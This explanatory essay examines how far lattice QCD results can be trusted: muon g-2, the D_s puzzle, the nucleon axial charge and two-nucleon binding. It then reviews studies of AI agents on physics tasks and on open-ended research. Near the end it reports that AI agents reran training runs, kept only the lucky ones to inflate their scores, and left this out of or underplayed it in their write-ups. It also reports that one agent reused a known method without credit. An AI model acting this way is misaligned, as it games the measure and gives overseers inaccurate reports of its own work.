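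Anyone who took agreement with experiment as proof of BMW's value was therefore assuming that $a_{\text{new}}$ is zero, which is what the experimenters had set out to test. An error in the lattice calculation could also have cancelled a real contribution from new particles, and the agreement would have looked just as good. To find out which HVP value was right, physicists needed a comparison that didn't use the muon's measured magnetism.

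### Windows

They got one by cutting the integral over $t$ into pieces. The RBC/UKQCD collaboration introduced these pieces, called windows, in 2018. The standard middle window multiplies the integrand by

$$W(t)=\frac12\left[\tanh\frac{t-0.4}{0.15}-\tanh\frac{t-1.0}{0.15}\right]$$

with $t$ in femtometres. This weight is 0.96 at 0.7 fm, falls to one half at 0.4 and 1.0 fm, and is 0.02 at 0.1 and 1.3 fm. The smooth edges avoid the extra grid errors that a sudden cut would cause.

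At 2 fm the weight is about two millionths, so the late times, where the noise and the box corrections are worst, hardly matter. The window also removes the earliest times, which have complicated grid errors. The remaining part is about a third of the HVP, and many groups can calculate it to 1% or better. Collider data give the same window through the formula for $G(t)$, so the two methods can be compared directly.

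According to Wittig, a 2018 value from RBC/UKQCD and a 2021 value from the Extended Twisted Mass Collaboration (ETMC) disagreed with the other early values for the light-quark contribution, the largest part of the window. In 2022 and early 2023, six groups posted new results that agreed with BMW's, including replacements for both of these values. Together, the groups used six different ways of putting quarks on the grid, so a fault peculiar to staggered quarks could not explain the agreement.

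Two groups revised their results into line with the others. One of them, RBC/UKQCD, reached its new value through a blind analysis, so it is unlikely to have drifted towards the answer it expected.

For the light-quark part of the window, Wittig puts the disagreement between the lattice average and the older collider data at 6.8 standard errors. BMW's original disagreement over the full HVP was 2.1 standard errors. The discrepancy itself, at 3% to 4% of the window, had not grown much, but the errors had become much smaller.

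The windows also narrowed down the energies responsible for the disagreement. The lattice and collider data agreed for times below 0.4 fm. Because the factor $e^{-Et}$ suppresses high energies more strongly as $t$ grows, a disagreement that appears only at later times must come from fairly low energies. Further analysis traced it to roughly 600 to 900 MeV, where two-pion production dominates and where KLOE and BaBar already disagreed.

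In 2020, a sceptic could suppose that BMW had made a mistake in the box correction or in the treatment of staggered quarks. By early 2023, the sceptic had to suppose that several groups, with different treatments of quarks and different code, had all made a mistake that affected the middle window but not the short one and was unrelated to the box. Such a mistake is possible, since all the groups simulate the same theory and share some methods, but it is much less likely than a mistake by one group.

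### CMD-3

In February 2023 CMD-3, an experiment at the VEPP-2000 collider in Novosibirsk, reported a measurement of two-pion production that was higher than the earlier ones. This widened the disagreement among collider experiments. In the energy range that matters most, CMD-3 and KLOE differ by 5.1 standard errors, compared with 2.8 between KLOE and BaBar.

CMD-3 changes the energy of its beams step by step and counts collisions at each setting, while KLOE and BaBar kept their beams fixed and used collisions in which an electron or positron first radiates a photon, leaving less energy for the collision. The fixed-beam method relies heavily on computer programs that model the radiation, and physicists are now re-examining those programs. But this can't fully explain the disagreement between the experiments, because CMD-3 also disagrees with its predecessor, CMD-2, which varied its beam energy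 too.

If physicists replace the older two-pion data with CMD-3's, the collider value for the middle window rises to 235.6 and agrees with the lattice. *Muon g-2* describes a way to test this agreement over the whole range of times, which adds the lattice result up to some time $t_1$ to the collider result from there on. If the two are consistent, the total will be the same for any $t_1$. With lattice data that the Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations had published in 2019, the total stays constant with CMD-3's measurements but drifts with the older ones as $t_1$ changes.

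The lattice results favour CMD-3, but that doesn't make CMD-3 independent proof of the lattice results, because it would be circular to discard KLOE and BaBar for disagreeing with the lattice and then cite the remaining collider data as confirmation. Independently of the lattice, CMD-3 did show that the quoted errors on at least some of the collider measurements had been much too small, so the precise value that BMW had contradicted no longer had a firm basis.

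### The 2025 White Paper

The Theory Initiative's second White Paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), switched from collider measurements to lattice results for its HVP value. Aliberti and colleagues judged the collider measurements too inconsistent to average and gave no collider value, though they found no scientific grounds for rejecting any of the experiments. They adopted a lattice average of 713.2 ± 6.1, calculated mainly by averaging the results for each window separately and adding the window averages.

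The new value is 20 higher than the old one, a difference of five times the error quoted in 2020. It is also less precise, with an error of 0.9% instead of 0.6%, because nobody could still defend the smaller error.

With this HVP, the measured magnetism exceeds the prediction by 38 ± 63 in units of $10^{-11}$, or 3.8 ± 6.3 in the units used here. The White Paper appeared on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement, and the prediction stayed the same afterwards. Publishing first counts only modestly in the prediction's favour, because Fermilab's earlier results had already fixed the measured value to within about 2 units, and the final value was unlikely to be very different.

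A difference of 3.8 ± 6.3 also does not show that there are no new particles. A contribution of 24, which the 2020 value seemed to require, is now about three standard errors away, but a contribution of 10 would be consistent with the difference. The theoretical error is about four times the experimental one, so most of Fermilab's precision cannot be used until the theoretical error shrinks.

### Results since then

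The table shows what each HVP value implies when everything else comes from the 2025 White Paper and the final Fermilab measurement. The last column is calculated as if the errors were independent.

| Source of the HVP | HVP | Measured minus predicted | In combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider data, 2020 consensus | 693.1 ± 4.0 | 23.9 ± 4.4 | 5.5 |
| BMW, 2020 | 707.5 ± 5.5 | 9.5 ± 5.8 | 1.6 |
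| Mainz group, 2024 | 724.9 ± 7.0 | −7.9 ± 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Lattice average, 2025 White Paper | 713.2 ± 6.1 | 3.8 ± 6.3 | 0.6 |
| BMW with collider specialists, published 2026 | 715.1 ± 3.4 | 1.9 ± 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues, October 2026 | 714.9 ± 8.1 | 2.1 ± 8.3 | 0.3 |

The most precise entry is BMW's hybrid, which takes the part beyond 2.8 fm from collider data. The collider experiments disagree in a region that includes 770 MeV, but this part depends mostly on lower energies, where they agree, because each energy's contribution is weighted by $e^{-Et}$. At 0.4 fm this factor is only about twice as large for 400 MeV as for 770 MeV, but at 2.8 fm it is about 190 times as large. Stokes and colleagues found that the collider and lattice values also agree between 2.8 and 3.5 fm, although the lattice errors there are larger.

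Alexandrou and colleagues belong to ETMC, whose 2021 window value had been one of the two exceptions. Their new result for the full HVP is 2.4 standard errors above the 2020 consensus. Their work also shows why groups have to define carefully what they compare. Before adding the effects of electric charge and unequal quark masses, the team gets 714.8 with one definition of the simplified theory and 720.0 with another. Neither is wrong, but anyone who compared the 720.0 with another group's value under the other definition would mistake the difference in definitions for a disagreement between the results.

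Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, computed the next set of corrections to the HVP, which are about seventy times smaller. Their result shows the same pattern, differing from the older collider data by 4.6 standard errors. It is not independent support for the lattice, because both contributions come from the same kind of $G(t)$ and the team was extending its own earlier work. An error in the team's $G(t)$ would make both results wrong.

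The lattice case is weakest at times beyond 1 fm, which contribute more than half of the HVP. The striking agreement of 2022 and 2023 was in the middle window. In 2024, three collaborations produced precise light-quark results for the later times, and *Muon g-2* noted some tension among them. The Mainz group's total is about 10 above BMW's, or 1.3 combined errors, so the two are compatible but agree less closely than the window results do. All the recent totals are above the old consensus, and physicists can be fairly confident that it was too low, though they are less certain by how much.

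Nobody has yet explained why the collider experiments disagree. Alexandrou and colleagues described the conflict as unresolved in October 2026. BaBar, KLOE and other teams have been working on new analyses, and some theorists hope to replace the disputed data with data from decays of the tau, a heavier relative of the muon. To do so, they must correct for the difference between charged and neutral pions, and they can't yet calculate that correction reliably.

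MUonE, a planned experiment at CERN, would scatter muons off electrons and measure how the HVP changes the force between them, with a target precision of better than 0.5%. This would test the lattice value directly, without relying on hadron production or on assumptions about whether new particles affect the muon's magnetism. The full apparatus cannot be used until after a long shutdown of CERN's accelerators that began in 2026.

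## Calculations that agreed and were wrong

BMW's muon result contradicted the accepted value and has held up so far. But lattice groups have also agreed with one another for years on a number that was wrong. In other cases, the result of a single careful calculation passed every available test and later shifted by twice its quoted error, or physicists disputed a method while its results looked fine.

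### The $D_s$ puzzle

The $D_s$ meson, a charm quark bound to a strange antiquark, sometimes decays into a neutrino and either a muon or a tau. The decay rate is proportional to the square of the decay constant $f_{D_s}$, which measures how readily the quark and antiquark annihilate. Experimenters infer $f_{D_s}$ from the measured rate, and lattice physicists calculate it from QCD.

In 2005 the Fermilab Lattice and MILC collaborations predicted a $D_s$ decay constant of 249 ± 16 MeV, and a first measurement agreed. *High Precision determination of the π, K, D and $D_s$ decay constants* (Follana, Davies and colleagues, 2007), from the HPQCD collaboration, reported 241 ± 3 MeV. Its decay constants for the pion, kaon and D meson, and its masses for the D and $D_s$, were all close to the measured values. The group also ran its fits on hundreds of invented data sets with known answers. About 70%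 of the results fell within one error bar of the truth, roughly the share expected if the error bars are correct.

New measurements came out higher. Dobrescu and Kronfeld (2008), in *Accumulating evidence for nonstandard leptonic decays of $D_s$ mesons*, averaged the results of three experiments and got 277 ± 9 MeV, which was 3.8 combined errors above the lattice value. Doubling the lattice error would still have left a gap of 3.3 combined errors. They proposed that an undiscovered particle was contributing to the decays, either a charged relative of the Higgs boson or a leptoquark, which turns quarks into particles like the muon. By then HPQCD had calculated more than 15 "gold-plated" quantities, and *Precision charm physics, $m_c$ and $\alpha_s$ from lattice QCD* (2008) noted that the $D_s$ value was the first to disagree with experiment.

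Both explanations soon ran into trouble. Doršner, Fajfer and colleagues (2009), in *Can scalar leptoquarks explain the $f_{D_s}$ puzzle?*, found that the simplest leptoquarks could not naturally account for the muon and tau decays together. The charged Higgs model predicted an equally large excess in D meson decays, where theory and experiment agreed. Meanwhile the numbers moved:

| | Lattice (MeV) | Measured (MeV) | Gap in combined errors |
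|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2008 | 241 ± 3 | 277 ± 9 | 3.8 |
| Late 2009 | 242.6 ± 2.9 | 257.8 ± 5.9 | 2.3 |
| October 2010 | 248.0 ± 2.5 | 257.3 ± 5.3 | 1.6 |

The measured value fell by 20 MeV and the lattice value rose by 7 MeV, so experiment accounts for about three quarters of the change. *The $f_{D_s}$ Puzzle* (Kronfeld, 2009) attributes the drop in the measured value to two main causes. First, CLEO had collected more decays, and its new average was lower. Second, the Heavy Flavor Averaging Group had noticed a mismatch in BaBar's analysis, which compared muon decays with decays that produce a phi meson. BaBar identified the phi using a narrow mass range in one step and a range almost three times as wide in another. Correcting for this lowered BaBar's value by 16%.

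The problem on the lattice side was mainly in setting the scale. HPQCD measured lengths in units of $r_1$, the distance at which the force $F$ between two fixed colour charges satisfies $r_1^2F(r_1)=1$. A simulation gives $r_1/a$, where $a$ is the grid spacing, but no experiment measures $r_1$, so HPQCD inferred it from an energy gap in the upsilon and got 0.321 ± 0.005 fm. In 2009 MILC obtained 0.3108 ± 0.0022 fm using the pion's decay constant, and HPQCD's own reanalysis gave 0.3133 ± 0.0023 fm. A shorter $r_1$ means a finer grid and higher energies. *The CKM matrix and flavor physics from lattice QCD* (2009) predicted that the new scale would raise $f_{D_s}$ by about 5 MeV and that the puzzle might soon disappear.

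In *Precision $D_s$ decay constant from full lattice QCD*, Davies, McNeile and colleagues (2010) then updated the HPQCD calculation with the new value of the scale $r_1$, two finer grids and better-tuned quark masses. The result rose by 2.7%, twice the old error. They attribute 1.5% to the new scale. The rest came from smaller adjustments that all happened to raise the result. The 2007 budget had added the errors for these in quadrature, as if they would partly cancel. In that budget, HPQCD had already identified the scale as the largest source of error, at 1.0% out of a total of 1.3%.

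In the 2007 results, the calculated $D_s$ mass was 1,962 ± 6 MeV, and the measured mass was 1,968 MeV. It was reasonable to count this as agreement, but the difference was a faint sign of a problem. The new scale raised the calculated mass by about the same amount.

Other lattice groups did not catch the error. Several published values of $f_{D_s}$ after 2007, but their uncertainties were so large that the values agreed with HPQCD's and often with experiment. A European group using a different kind of quark got 244 ± 8 MeV. Fermilab Lattice and MILC had based their scale on nearly the same information as HPQCD, and both calculations used MILC's configurations. Such sharing was hard to avoid. As late as 2013, every existing result for a few heavy-quark quantities came from overlapping ensembles, according to *Quark Flavor Physics Review* (El-Khadra, 2014). *Recent results from Lattice QCD*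 (2014) reported that no significant $D_s$ puzzle remained.

### The fourth root

MILC's configurations were also at the centre of an argument about whether they represented QCD at all. MILC had used staggered quarks, which require the fourth root of the quark determinant. If the four copies of each quark were identical, this would be exact:

$$\left[(\det D)^4\right]^{1/4}=\det D$$

On a grid the four copies differ slightly, by amounts that shrink as the grid spacing does. The root then gives a blend of four different quarks, which doesn't correspond to any ordinary set of grid equations for a single quark. Dobrescu and Kronfeld, who relied on these configurations, acknowledged that at finite spacing the method slightly violates locality and the rule that probabilities add up to one, but argued that the violations vanish at zero spacing.

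Creutz argued from about 2006 that they don't. The staggered determinant depends only on the square of the quark mass $m$, so it is the same for $m$ and $-m$, and taking a root can't introduce a dependence on the sign. But in QCD with a single quark, the sign of $m$ has physical effects because of a quantum phenomenon called the chiral anomaly.

Defenders replied that real quarks have positive masses, and that for positive masses the theory is correct if physicists take the lattice spacing to zero before making the mass very small. They conceded that rooting fails at zero or negative mass, but the physical results don't depend on simulations at those masses. Follana and colleagues summed up the practitioners' attitude by calling the procedure "ugly" but apparently valid.

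Kronfeld describes a numerical test from 2007 in which theorists took their formula for how pions made of rooted staggered quarks should behave and replaced the ¼ in it with a free parameter. The fit gave 0.28 ± 0.03. This is encouraging, but the formula assumes that rooting behaves much as its defenders expect, so the test could not settle Creutz's objection. Agreement with experiment couldn't settle it either, because any error from rooting might have been small in the quantities people had checked. In 2008 a doubter could also have blamed rooting for the $D_s$ discrepancy, which later shrank without any change to the rooting.

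Better evidence came from calculations using types of lattice quark that need no rooting, which give matching values for $f_K/f_\pi$ and for the middle window of the muon calculation. Most lattice physicists now accept rooting. There is still no complete proof that it is valid, but any error it causes in these quantities must be smaller than about one per cent.

### The axial charge

The axial charge $g_A$ describes how strongly the spin of a nucleon (a proton or neutron) responds to the weak force, and it helps set the lifetime of a free neutron. By 2012, experimenters had measured it as 1.2701 ± 0.0025. It should be one of the easier nucleon properties to calculate, because the nucleon can stay at rest and the hardest kind of quark diagram cancels.

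For about ten years, lattice calculations of the nucleon axial charge came out too low. Capitani, Della Morte and colleagues (2012), in *The nucleon axial charge in lattice QCD with controlled errors*, cite thirteen papers, going back to 2002, with results typically 10% to 15% below experiment. The gap did not narrow as groups moved to lighter, more realistic quarks, and it often widened. An early result by Edwards, Fleming and colleagues, in *The nucleon axial charge in full lattice QCD*, agreed with experiment, but its statistical error was 7%.

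These groups used different quarks, codes and configurations. One popular explanation for the shortfall was that their boxes were too small. In *Nucleon axial charge in 2+1 flavor dynamical lattice QCD*, Yamazaki, Aoki and colleagues (2008) compared boxes of 1.8 and 2.7 fm. They got lower values in the smaller box at all three quark masses they could compare, though the difference never exceeded 1.5 combined errors. They also found that results from several groups fell close to a single curve when plotted against $ML$, the pion mass times the box length. After correcting for box size, they got 1.20 ± 0.07. In *Finite-size scaling in nucleon axial charge from 2+1-flavor DWF lattice QCD*, Lin and Ohta (2012) still attributed a shortfall of about 10% to box size.

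The other suspect was excited-state contamination. A program can't create a pure proton. It applies a combination of quark fields that also produces heavier states with the same quantum numbers, such as a proton accompanied by pions. Keeping only the lightest of these, the signal after a time $t$ is

$$C(t)=A_0e^{-Mt}+A_1e^{-(M+\Delta)t}$$

where $M$ is the proton's mass and $\Delta$ is the energy gap to the heavier state. The second term dies away faster, so physicists wait until the proton dominates.

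To get $g_A$, the program creates the proton, lets the weak current act on it at time $t$, and absorbs it at time $t_s$. The heavier state can contaminate both halves of the interval. Dividing by $C(t_s)$ gives approximately

$$R(t,t_s)=g_A+b\left[e^{-\Delta t}+e^{-\Delta(t_s-t)}\right]$$

Suppose that $g_A=1.27$, $b=-0.15$, and $\Delta$ is 2 per fm, or about 395 MeV. With $t_s=1$ fm, $R$ is 1.157 at $t=0.4$ fm, 1.160 at 0.5 fm and 1.157 at 0.6 fm. That looks like a perfect plateau, and it is almost 9% too low. The values are flat because one exponential falls while the other rises. A longer interval would reveal the problem:

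| $t_s$ | $R$ at the midpoint | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 fm | 1.160 | 8.7% |
| 1.3 fm | 1.188 | 6.4% |
| 2.0 fm | 1.229 | 3.2% |
| 3.0 fm | 1.255 | 1.2% |

Groups kept $t_s$ near 1 fm because of the noise. For a proton at the real quark masses, the ratio of noise to signal grows about 40-fold with every extra femtometre. Going from 1 to 3 fm would take around three million times as many configurations for the same precision. So the groups all made roughly the same compromise, whatever quarks or code they used.

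The researchers had considered contamination from excited states. Yamazaki and colleagues used an interval of more than 1.37 fm, the longest anyone had tried in a simulation with quark loops. Dinter, Alexandrou and colleagues (2011), in *Precision Study of Excited State Effects in Nucleon Matrix Elements*, made about 7,500 measurements to look for this contamination and found a negligible effect on $g_A$, but they tested only one pion mass, one box size and one lattice spacing.

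Capitani and colleagues, however, found that $R$ rose by about 10% on one ensemble as they increased $t_s$ from 0.8 to 1.26 fm. They then summed $R$ over all $t$ and fitted a straight line to the sum as a function of $t_s$. The slope is $g_A$, with contamination that shrinks like $e^{-\Delta t_s}$ instead of $e^{-\Delta t_s/2}$. In the invented example, sums at 0.7 and 1.3 fm give a slope of 1.227, which has less than half the error of the 1 fm plateau.

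Their data gave 1.173 ± 0.038 with the usual plateau method and 1.223 ± 0.063, before systematic errors, with the sums. This comparison alone proves little, because the two values agree with each other and the second agrees with experiment partly because its error is larger. Their test of the box explanation is more informative. When they included a term $e^{-ML}$ in the fit to the plateau data, they found a sizeable correction that brought the result up to experiment, but the correction vanished when they did the same with the sums. A state containing a proton and pions depends on the size of the box, so contamination can easily look like a box effect. The single curve in $ML$ was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed.

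Other groups later came to similar conclusions. *Variational Approach to the Calculation of $g_A$* (2012) used a combination of operators designed to produce a purer proton and found that excited states could lower $g_A$ when source and sink were too close. *Hadron Structure and Spectrum from the Lattice* (2015) still showed all recent results slightly below experiment and named excited states as the most likely cause. However, *On the effect of excited states in lattice calculations* (2016) reported that the leading approximation for states with one extra pion predicts contamination that makes $g_A$ too high. The shortfall must then come from states that this approximation doesn't describe well, or partly from other errors.

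*FLAG Review 2019* gives averages for the nucleon axial charge of 1.251 ± 0.033 with charm loops and 1.254 ± 0.034 without, both consistent with experiment. None of the nucleon calculations in *FLAG Review 2021* received the top grade for controlling excited states. *Extraction of the nucleon axial form factor from Lattice QCD* (Alvarado and Alvarez-Ruso, 2026) obtains 1.257 ± 0.011 from recent lattice data, which is between one and two errors below the measured value. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) reports that excited states are broadly accepted as a leading cause of the old discrepancy.

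If nobody had measured $g_A$, physicists would have had little reason to doubt a dozen results from separate groups, most of which agreed on a value more than 10% too low.

### Two nucleons

No measurement can expose such an error when the simulated particles don't exist in nature. A real proton and neutron bind weakly to form a deuteron, and two real neutrons narrowly fail to bind. Lattice groups began by simulating pairs of nucleons with quarks much heavier than the real ones, because the noise is less severe with heavy quarks. Nobody knew in advance whether these pairs would bind.

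Most groups used the direct method, which gets the energy of a pair of nucleons from how fast the signal decays. If the energy settles below that of two separate nucleons and stays there in larger boxes, the pair is bound. *Are two nucleons bound in lattice QCD for heavy quark masses?* (2017) reports that every study of this kind had found both the deuteron and the two-neutron state bound. The HAL QCD collaboration worked out the force between the nucleons from how the signal depends on their separation, then calculated whether that force could bind them. It found no bound pair at any of five quark masses, with pion masses from 469 to 1,171 MeV. *Nuclear physics from QCD on lattice* (2015) attributes the disagreement to a "plateau crisis" in the direct method. In principle the two methods should agree, and for a pair of pions they do.

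The direct method had reasonable support. According to *Quantum fluctuations of quarks and gluons in nuclei* (2025), different ways of creating the quarks led to the same plateau, and the energy barely changed with the size of the box, as it should for a bound state. But some of these calculations created the two nucleons as a compact cluster of six quarks and absorbed them as separate nucleons. With the same operator at both ends, every state adds to the signal with a positive weight, so the apparent energy can only fall towards the true one. With different operators, some weights can be negative, and the apparent energy can drop below every real energy level.

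The levels are also very close together. In a box 7 fm wide, two nucleons of mass 1,600 MeV have energy levels about 20 MeV apart, so contamination from the second level takes about 10 fm to fall by a factor of $e$. Suppose the lowest level is exactly that of two free nucleons, with energy $E_0$, and the signal is

$$C(t)=e^{-E_0t}\left[1-0.4\,e^{-\delta_1t}+0.05\,e^{-\delta_2t}\right]$$

where $\delta_1$ is 20 MeV and $\delta_2$ is 500 MeV. The apparent energy is minus the slope of $\ln C(t)$:

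| Time (fm) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent binding energy (MeV) | 8.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With errors of 1 or 2 MeV, the first five values look like a plateau at 9 MeV, although nothing is bound. Noise hides the signal long before the apparent binding fades. *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* (2025) constructs a similar example, with five exponentials and realistic energy gaps, that produces a convincing false plateau in the range of times an earlier study used.

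Variational calculations avoid most of this problem. They use several operators at both ends and collect all the combinations in a matrix $C_{ij}(t)$. Solving

$$C(t)\,v=\lambda(t)\,C(t_0)\,v$$

gives one $\lambda$ for each energy level, so neighbouring levels no longer blur together. New algorithms for the quark equations made this affordable for pairs of nucleons. *A variational study of two-nucleon systems with lattice QCD* (2021) applied the method with pions of 806 MeV, in one box and at one lattice spacing, and called its own picture inconclusive. By 2025, three groups had compared the two approaches. As *Quantum fluctuations of quarks and gluons in nuclei* reports, all three found that variational energies differed significantly from those of the older calculations and gave no evidence that either pair was bound.

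*Nuclear Forces for Precision Nuclear Physics* (2022) sets out how supporters of the earlier results defended them. A variational energy is only an upper limit, so if none of the chosen operators produces the bound state efficiently, the calculation can miss it and give the next level up. Supporters also argued that a false plateau would need a delicate cancellation, and that it would be surprising if the cancellation persisted in a different box.

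The evidence now favours no binding at these quark masses, though an upper limit can't exclude a state missed by every operator. The dispute has lasted more than ten years, partly because groups could not compare their results with a measurement. Writing code faster won't resolve it, because even flawless code would not by itself rule out a false plateau in the deuteron and triton signals that LQCDMaster analysed.

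### Different method or more data

The two-nucleon case best fits the view that using a different method finds errors and repetition doesn't. Repeating the direct calculation in bigger boxes and with other quark sources had made the evidence for binding look stronger, and only HAL QCD's method and the variational method cast doubt on it.

The axial charge fits in a narrower sense. Groups had already changed the quarks, the code and the configurations, so their results were largely independent, but they still agreed on a wrong value. It helped to change the one step they shared, their treatment of excited states. A measurement had shown that something was wrong, but not which step to change.

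The $D_s$ puzzle is a counterexample. Most of the gap closed because CLEO collected more data and an averaging panel read BaBar's analysis closely. On the lattice side, the collaboration that had published the low value recalibrated the scale and corrected it, using the same kind of quark and many of the same configurations. The calculation with different quarks had agreed with the low value because its uncertainty was too large to reveal a 3% shift. A different method also has to be precise enough to detect the error. For rooting, calculations with other kinds of quark increased confidence in the results but did not correct them.

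The four cases are also a biased sample, because physicists know about these problems from disagreements between methods or with measurements. If every method in use made the same mistake about a quantity that nobody can measure, that mistake would not be among them.

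## Controlled studies of AI researchers and AI checkers

In ordinary research, physicists can count only the mistakes they find. The organisers of a controlled study know the right answer in advance, or work with someone who does, so they can also count mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Such studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the best AI agents get nearly all well-defined physics calculations right but do badly when they have to decide for themselves what would answer a question. AI checkers find errors that experts missed, but different models tend to miss the same errors as each other.

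### Fifty unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked specialists for problems that they had solved but not published. Many contributors changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem, for example, changes the number of dimensions in a published black hole calculation from five to four. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care where they become singular. A physicist who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to solve the problem. Three of the 50 problems concern lattice theories. The team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

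Each agent got the problem without hints, could write and run programs, and usually had eight hours. The team turned formulas into numbers that are hard to guess, then compared the agent's final number with the contributor's.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
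| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Each agent attempted the set once under each condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The agents did about as well without web search, although many problems need formulas from specialist papers. The team infers that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

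No agent solved the one problem that Astra failed, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The problem depends partly on a play on words in the question.

Astra at first scored only about 90%. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that when the team showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The contributors rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, after which Astra's answers matched theirs. The change in score implies that about four or five of the 50 expert answers had been wrong, even though the experts had chosen the problems themselves.

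This rechecking began with the disagreements. If Astra and a contributor had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. The 98% therefore partly measures agreement, although most of the answers are probably right.

### Right answers marked wrong

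Other physics tests had given much lower scores. To learn why, a team led from Yale University (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on four benchmarks and collected every question on which all its attempts were marked wrong. Physicists in the relevant subfields then looked for the cause of each failure.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Model's error | Correct answer marked wrong | Flawed question or reference answer |
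|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures were errors in physics. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt6P/18$. These are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. Including two other benchmarks, which the team audited differently, the count is 19 errors by the model in 308 cases.

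After the team removed the flawed HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 21% of its attempts at the remaining 116. On the other five benchmarks, its failure rate after correction was between 5% and 13%.

The auditors could see the model's answer while they judged the reference answer, so a persuasive derivation might have swayed them. This is less of a concern for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, because the official answers were not available and the auditors derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on all 70 problems was 32%. On the 56 that the team had the expertise to audit, the model scored 83% before anyone had changed a question.

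The model's real errors resemble some that physicists make. In one problem, three of four attempts took a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity. The paper was correct, but the sign did not apply to this calculation. Schwartz's Claude made the same type of mistake when it borrowed a formula from another physical system.

### Open-ended research

Benchmark questions specify what to calculate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without that help, using the research questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the structure of the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage and extra credit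 for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had done all the engineering with almost no human help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines. Its first ideas were similar to those of the human authors, but it tested them on small or artificial data sets and dropped them when the tests failed. In the study of personalities, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, it tried six ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings and concluded from their failure that no such method would help, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

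Small tests can lead to wrong negative conclusions. Suppose that three ideas all work, but each test is so small that it detects a working idea only 30% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one failed test would then discard all three with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

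*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test with a numerical score. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method for language models. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

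On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it was much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well, which is like reporting only the highest of twenty analyses. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

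Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, read the agents' code and logs and found no significant misreporting. Their agents began with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. The two studies differed in both models and incentives. Epoch AI asked its agents for a higher score, which a lucky run can produce, while the agents in the Kirgis study wrote papers for review, which can report negative results. Two studies are too few to tell whether the models or the incentives explain the different findings.

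Newer models have since done better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reimplementing SDPO, but did not name the method in its write-up. None of the models matched the original method.

### Why both results can be true

The age of the models does not seem to explain the contrast. Astra is newer than the agents that failed at open-ended research, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both kinds of test. It answered correctly in 87% of attempts on the corrected version of CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, but recovered 15% of SDPO's gain in the open-ended research test. Ansari and colleagues also tried agents based on GPT models on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents solved none of them completely and made considerably less progress than similar agents made in mathematics.

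Chandra and colleagues point out that their test uses calculations with definite answers, which come late in research, after someone has decided which question matters, which approximation is acceptable, and what result would count as an answer. They add that when a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is equally interesting, and that in their experience current agents are poor at this.

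An agent also gets much clearer feedback on a calculation. It can compare a formula with a numerical evaluation, or check a limit where the answer is known, and try again if the results disagree. It has no such test for whether a data set is large enough to settle a question, or whether a failed experiment should end a line of work. Open problems in mathematics are a partial exception, because Lean can check a proof once the statement is fixed.

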